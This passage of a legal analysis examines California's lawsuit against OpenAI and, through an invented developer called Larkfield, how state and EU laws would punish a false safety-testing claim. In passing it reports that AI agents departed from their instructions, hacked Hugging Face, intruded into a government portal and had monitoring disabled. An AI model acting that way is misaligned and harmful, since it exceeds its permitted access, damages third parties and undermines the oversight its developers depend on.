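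An injunction might matter more to OpenAI than any of these sums. The state wants the court to order better monitoring and secure testing, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). A company that intentionally violates a UCL injunction can owe up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, and it risks contempt of court. The court would have to define secure testing precisely enough for OpenAI to know what to do and for the state to check that it complied.

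Restitution would return money that OpenAI obtained from people through unfair competition. The amount is easier to calculate for a defective product than for a misleading safety assurance, because the state would have to show which customers paid, or paid too much, because of the deception. Hugging Face's costs of repairing the damage from the attack it suffered are not money that OpenAI took from it.

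Disgorgement would go further by taking away OpenAI's profits from the misconduct even if they did not come from identifiable victims. The California Supreme Court limited this remedy in private UCL cases in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), but a state law passed in 2023 (AB 1366) lets the Attorney General seek it. The amount would still be difficult to calculate, because an experimental model earns nothing before its release and the state would have to trace later profits to the unsafe tests or the assurances about them.

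### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies that it has hidden the problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour of agents that depart from their instructions. It had published a detailed technical report and an independent one that it commissioned, according to The Vanguard USA. It had also notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for identifying such behaviour.

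Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He promised to keep working with the Attorney General on safety standards for the whole industry. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* reports that OpenAI told reporters it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes this and points to the June intrusion into the Australian government's health statistics portal.

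OpenAI's publications after July could persuade a judge to impose a smaller penalty, or to decide that an injunction is unnecessary because the company has already changed its practices, but they cannot make an earlier misleading statement true. They also helped the state, which took the report about disabled monitoring from them. Other developers may so conclude that candour after an incident is dangerous, although concealing the incident could break the duty to report critical safety incidents.

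The argument that other laboratories also lose control of their agents is a poor defence to the fraudulent limb, because if every developer does, OpenAI had even less reason to promise that its sandboxes would contain them. The argument is stronger against the other claims. A judge deciding whether the testing was unreasonable might ask what a careful developer could have done, and widespread failures would suggest that no reliable method yet exists. The state could reply that a company without a reliable method should not have run the tests.

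Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, they accuse the companies of developing systems that the companies cannot control. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction under the UCL but not civil penalties, and since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

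Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely reassured the public. The nonprofits argue nearly the opposite, saying the developers "have been frank" about the danger and relying on their warnings of catastrophe. In its defense against the state, OpenAI might argue that nobody could feel safe after hearing those warnings. But a general warning that AI may be dangerous does not correct a specific assurance about a sandbox, and someone who heard the warning may still believe the assurance.

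### The dispute over the subpoenas

The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". The rest of OpenAI's response was blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

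OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times, Myrow reports. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can hold many meetings without handing over its records. Records, such as an internal alert with a date and a list of recipients, are much more useful than briefings for proving a false statement. The company chooses what to present in a briefing, and unless officials take careful notes, the two sides may later disagree about what was said.

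The state would probably need at least these records to prove its case about OpenAI's statements:

- a dated list of all the losses of control, to show how many preceded each assurance;
- monitoring alerts and staff messages from the weeks before the July attack, to show whether employees ignored the signs or missed them;
- drafts and approval records for the public assurances, to show what their authors checked;
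- the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke.

Only OpenAI is likely to hold all of these. The number 80 came from the company, and the state cannot independently check whether the count is complete. If OpenAI had deliberately understated it, the reply itself might be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53. Refusing to answer would not violate SB 53's ban on such statements, whereas an incomplete reply to the European Commission can lead to a fine.

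Only 47 days passed between 30 September and the filing of the suit, so OpenAI might argue that it didn't have time to finish collecting and reviewing records on dozens of incidents before the state sued. Bonta could instead have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, but suing gave him stronger tools. In a lawsuit, the state can demand documents, question employees under oath and ask the judge to punish a party that refuses. A judge can also let the state's lawyers see trade secrets or details of security weaknesses while keeping them from the public, so OpenAI has less reason to redact them.

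Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened", apart from any order the judge might make. A settlement before trial could keep most of that accounting from the public. Myrow reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its documents on the incident, so they may also pursue the records.

No court appears to have ruled on any part of California's case by early December 2026. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but no later filing seems to have become public. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal reply could come in mid-December unless the parties agree to extend the deadline. OpenAI could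 then ask the judge to dismiss all or part of the case by arguing that the state's allegations, even if true, do not show that it broke the law. The judge might then have to decide whether assurances such as "robust monitoring" are specific enough to deceive anyone.

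## One false safety statement tested under each law

In this invented case, Larkfield, a San Francisco developer, has a yearly turnover of $40 billion. Its frontier AI framework requires it to test whether the release version of each model could help someone make a biological weapon. In March 2027, a nearly finished model scores below the company's danger threshold on these tests. Engineers then train the model for three more weeks. Repeating the tests would delay the launch by a week, so the managers skip them and release the model on 20 April.

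Larkfield says four times that it completed the tests its framework requires and found the model below the threshold:

- in the system card, on the day of release;
- in an interview with its chief executive that week;
- in a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, which it sends to the responsible state offices;
- in June, in reply to a formal request from the AI Office, which asked whether Larkfield had run the tests on the version it placed on the market.

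The managers who approved these statements knew that nobody had tested the released version. The table assumes that the state laws are still in force and counts the confidential summary as one statement in each state. Each of the last three rows changes one fact.

| | California, SB 53 | New York and Illinois | California, UCL | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered by the fine for wrong information |
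| Interview | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Confidential summary | Probably covered | Probably covered | Only as a breach of SB 53 | Not covered |
| Reply to the AI Office | Covered on the wording | Covered on the wording, but the link to the state is weak | Only as a breach of SB 53 | Covered |
| What the enforcer must prove | The statement was materially false or misleading | The same | It was likely to deceive the public, or broke another law | The reply was incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and Larkfield was at least negligent |
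| Main defence | Good faith and reasonableness | The same | The claim was too vague to deceive | Larkfield was not negligent |
| Who could discover the falsehood | Employees, or an Attorney General with a subpoena | The same; in Illinois perhaps auditors from 2028 | As under SB 53 | Employees, or the AI Office by requesting test records |
| Maximum penalty | $4 million | $10 million in each state | $10,000, or far more if a court counts readers | $1.2 billion |
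| If staff believed the tests had been run | No penalty if the belief was reasonable | The same | Public statements still covered; lower penalty | No fine unless Larkfield was negligent |
| If the statement was a forecast that proved wrong | Usually no breach | Usually no breach | Usually no breach | Usually no breach |
| If Larkfield omitted the subject | No false statement, but perhaps a breach of other duties | The same | Covered only if Larkfield had to disclose it or told a half-truth | Still covered if the AI Office asked about it |

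### How each law treats the lie

The state clauses easily cover most of these statements because they don't limit a statement's form or audience. Larkfield's claim also concerns both catastrophic risk and framework compliance, the two subjects of the ban in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

The reply to the AI Office is the statement least certain to be covered. Courts in California and New York presume that their state's laws do not govern conduct elsewhere. Larkfield wrote the reply in San Francisco, which should satisfy a California court. The reply's only connection to New York is that New Yorkers can use the model. The New York State Senate's text requires only that the model be developed, deployed or operating in the state, so the wording favours the Attorney General, but a judge might hesitate to punish a letter sent from California to Brussels. The same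 difficulty would arise in Illinois.

Under the UCL, the system card and the interview are likely to deceive the public. The public does not read the confidential summary or the reply to the AI Office, so California would have to sue over those as unlawful practices, based on the breach of SB 53. If SB 53's good-faith exception excused those two statements, California would have no breach to rely on.

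The EU's fine for wrong information applies only to Larkfield's reply to officials. If they had asked about Larkfield's chatbot instead of the underlying model, the lower fine in Article 99(5) would apply, capped at $400 million for Larkfield.

Larkfield can't claim that it honestly believed its statement, so it would probably argue that the statement wasn't material. If independent researchers tested the released model in July and found it below the threshold, Larkfield would say that its conclusion was right and the error harmless. But Larkfield had claimed to have run tests, and an official deciding whether to investigate would want to know that nobody had run them. The state has the better argument on liability, though a judge might set a lower penalty because the model tested below the threshold. The EU provision has no materiality requirement, so under it the July result could affect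 only the size of the fine.

The enforcer would also have to prove that no test took place in April. A missing test log would be ambiguous, because Larkfield could say it had deleted or lost it. The enforcer would look for other traces of a test, such as charges for computing time, messages between the testers and a record of the version they loaded. If Larkfield could produce none of these, a court could reasonably infer that it did not run the test.

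### Who could discover it

Larkfield's four statements agree, so comparing them would not show that any of them is false. A California official who checked the confidential summary against the system card, for example, would find the same claim in both. Outside researchers can test the released model, but their results cannot show what Larkfield did before launch. Even if they found the model above the threshold, Larkfield could say that its own tests had been less demanding.

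The developer's testers know the statement is false, and the frontier AI laws of California and Illinois would protect them if they reported it. A tester in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Illinois's auditors start work only in 2028, so they might not examine a system card from April 2027. If an auditor did examine it and reported the falsehood in June 2028, California's time limit for penalties under SB 53 might already have expired, but Illinois, New York and the EU could still act.

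The AI Office has the best chance of discovering the lie from outside. It could ask Larkfield for the test log, the date training ended and the identifier of the released version. A genuine log from March would contradict the reply. To keep up the lie, Larkfield would have to forge a record, which would involve more employees and give the AI Office another false document to punish it for.

If the AI Office did discover the lie, the states might not learn of it for some time. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the information it gathers confidential, so an Attorney General would probably see the reply only by demanding it from Larkfield or after the Commission published a decision.

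### Three changes to the facts

Suppose first that the staff believed the tests had been run. The release checklist said "biological tests complete", and nobody noticed that the entry referred to the March version. Under the state clauses, the result depends on what Larkfield did to check. If a software fault copied the entry to the new version and the testing team confirmed it, the statements were probably reasonable and Larkfield would owe nothing for them. If the staff who wrote the statements never contacted the testing team, their sincere belief would not be enough to protect Larkfield.

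The answer could differ between statements. The chief executive was repeating an approved system card, and so has a better excuse than the people who wrote it. The AI Office asked specifically about the released version, so whoever drafted the reply had a clear reason to check the version number.

The result would be much the same in the EU because of its negligence requirement. The UCL would still cover the system card and the interview, because an honest mistake can deceive readers as much as a lie can. California and New York could still penalise Larkfield for not following its framework.

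Suppose Larkfield had instead forecast, before training ended, that the final model would stay below the threshold, and the model later exceeded it. A sincere forecast with a sound basis would probably break none of these laws.

The forecast would be misleading if Larkfield's own data suggested a different result. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60, and three versions tested at equal intervals during training scored 30, 42 and 54. The scores rose by 12 points each time, so the next version would score 66 if the trend continued. If Larkfield predicted a score below 60 without mentioning those results, it would imply a basis for the forecast that it didn't have. An Attorney General could then sue over a half-truth, and the Commission could treat the reply as misleading.

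Finally, suppose Larkfield never mentioned biological tests. The state clauses cover only statements, so silence alone does not break them. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* predicted that companies would find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts. The commenter is right about the interview, but leaving the tests out of the system card would be risky, because Larkfield must summarise its risk assessments there.

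Larkfield might reply that it had not done this assessment on the released version and so had nothing to summarise. That argument would help it against a charge of publishing an incomplete report, but Larkfield would have to admit that it had skipped the tests and so broken its framework. The omission would also be easier to notice than the lie, because anyone could compare the framework's list of tests with the system card.

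The UCL would cover the omission in narrower circumstances. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), a California appeals court held that an omission is actionable only if it contradicts something the company said or hides a fact the company had to disclose. The result under EU law would not change, because the AI Office asked about the tests and a reply that left them out would be incomplete. That reply could carry the full $1.2 billion fine.

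### The maximum penalties and a week's turnover

These totals assume that each statement is one violation wherever a provision covers it. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, four statements at $1 million each come to $4 million. In New York and Illinois, $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three come to $10 million. If a court reserved the higher rate for companies already penalised once, each of those two states could collect only $4 million.

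Skipping the tests was also a violation because the framework required them. Counting it would raise the maximum penalty to $5 million in California and $13 million in New York.

The EU's single fine could reach 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion. The UCL's maximum is $2,500 per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* (2026), so 400 violations would equal one $1 million penalty under SB 53. Four violations would cost Larkfield at most $10,000. If a court counted every reader of the system card as a violation, about 308,000 readers would raise the maximum to a week's turnover.

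Larkfield's weekly turnover is about $769 million. California's $4 million is 0.5% of that, or 53 minutes of turnover. New York's $10 million is 1.3%, or a little over two hours. The three states together could collect $24 million for the four statements, or about five hours of turnover. The EU's maximum equals 11 days of turnover.

Larkfield gained less than a week's turnover by lying, because its older models would have kept selling while the testers worked. Suppose launching a week early earned it an extra $20 million in profit. California's maximum penalty of $4 million would then not deter the lie even if Larkfield were certain to pay it. The three states' combined maximum of $24 million would deter it only if the chance of paying the full amount was above 83%. The EU's maximum would deter it if the chance of paying was above 1.7%.

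But the Commission would probably not impose the maximum. In the merger cases, Facebook paid €55 million for each of its two infringements, roughly a fifth of the maximum at its turnover of about $28 billion. General Electric, with a turnover of about $120 billion, paid roughly a twentieth. Larkfield would pay about $240 million at Facebook's rate, and the chance of paying would have to exceed 8% to cancel the $20 million gain. At General Electric's rate it would pay about $60 million, and the chance would have to exceed 33%. The EU's fine is still a much stronger deterrent than the states' penalties, but the difference is smaller than the maximums suggest.

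The state penalties matter more to a smaller company. New York's $10 million penalty would cost a developer with $500 million in annual turnover slightly more than a week's turnover (about $9.6 million). The fixed amounts therefore deter the smallest of the large developers reasonably well but hardly deter the biggest.

### Costs beyond the fine

Defenders of the state laws can reply that a fine is only part of what a company risks. A court might order Larkfield to change its practices, a lawsuit would expose its internal messages, and customers might leave. California's suit against OpenAI seeks penalties, such an order, and the surrender of profits.

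An injunction could cost more than the fine. If a quarter of Larkfield's turnover came from the new model, withdrawing it for one week would cost about $192 million, or 48 times California's maximum for the four statements. But Larkfield could largely avoid this loss by running the missing tests as soon as the state sued. If the model passed, a judge would have little reason to take it off the market. An order to run the tests would then cost Larkfield only what it had saved by skipping them in April.

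State officials may also hesitate to ask for a withdrawal. According to the Los Angeles Times, an August report put 2026 venture capital investment in California's AI industry at $366 billion, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but an order halting a leading product would put more of that income at risk.

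Disgorgement would take away Larkfield's $20 million profit from the lie. The law firm Steptoe expected California's prosecutors to enforce consumer law actively once they had this power. But disgorgement would only return Larkfield to where it would have been if it had told the truth. With a 50% chance of being caught, it would still gain $10 million on average from the lie, before any fine or legal costs.

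Forced disclosure is probably a greater threat to Larkfield. A message from a manager telling the testers to skip the April tests would help investors, customers and other states bring their own cases. Larkfield could limit this risk by settling early.

The effect of lost trust is harder to predict. The Volkswagen group sold more vehicles in 2016 than in 2015, the year it was exposed for using software to cheat on diesel emissions tests. The scandal eventually cost it more than €30 billion, including fines, and much of that went to buying back or repairing cars and compensating their owners. Larkfield's customers would have received a model that worked, so most would struggle to show a loss. Hospitals and government agencies might still cancel their contracts, because they often rely on a supplier's assurances when they buy.

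So the objection is right that the total could far exceed a state fine. But Larkfield would face these costs, like the fine, only if someone discovered the lie. Suppose its managers put the total damage at $500 million and the chance of discovery at 2%. The expected cost would be $10 million, half of what they stood to gain. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost would be $50 million and the lie would no longer pay, even with the fines unchanged.
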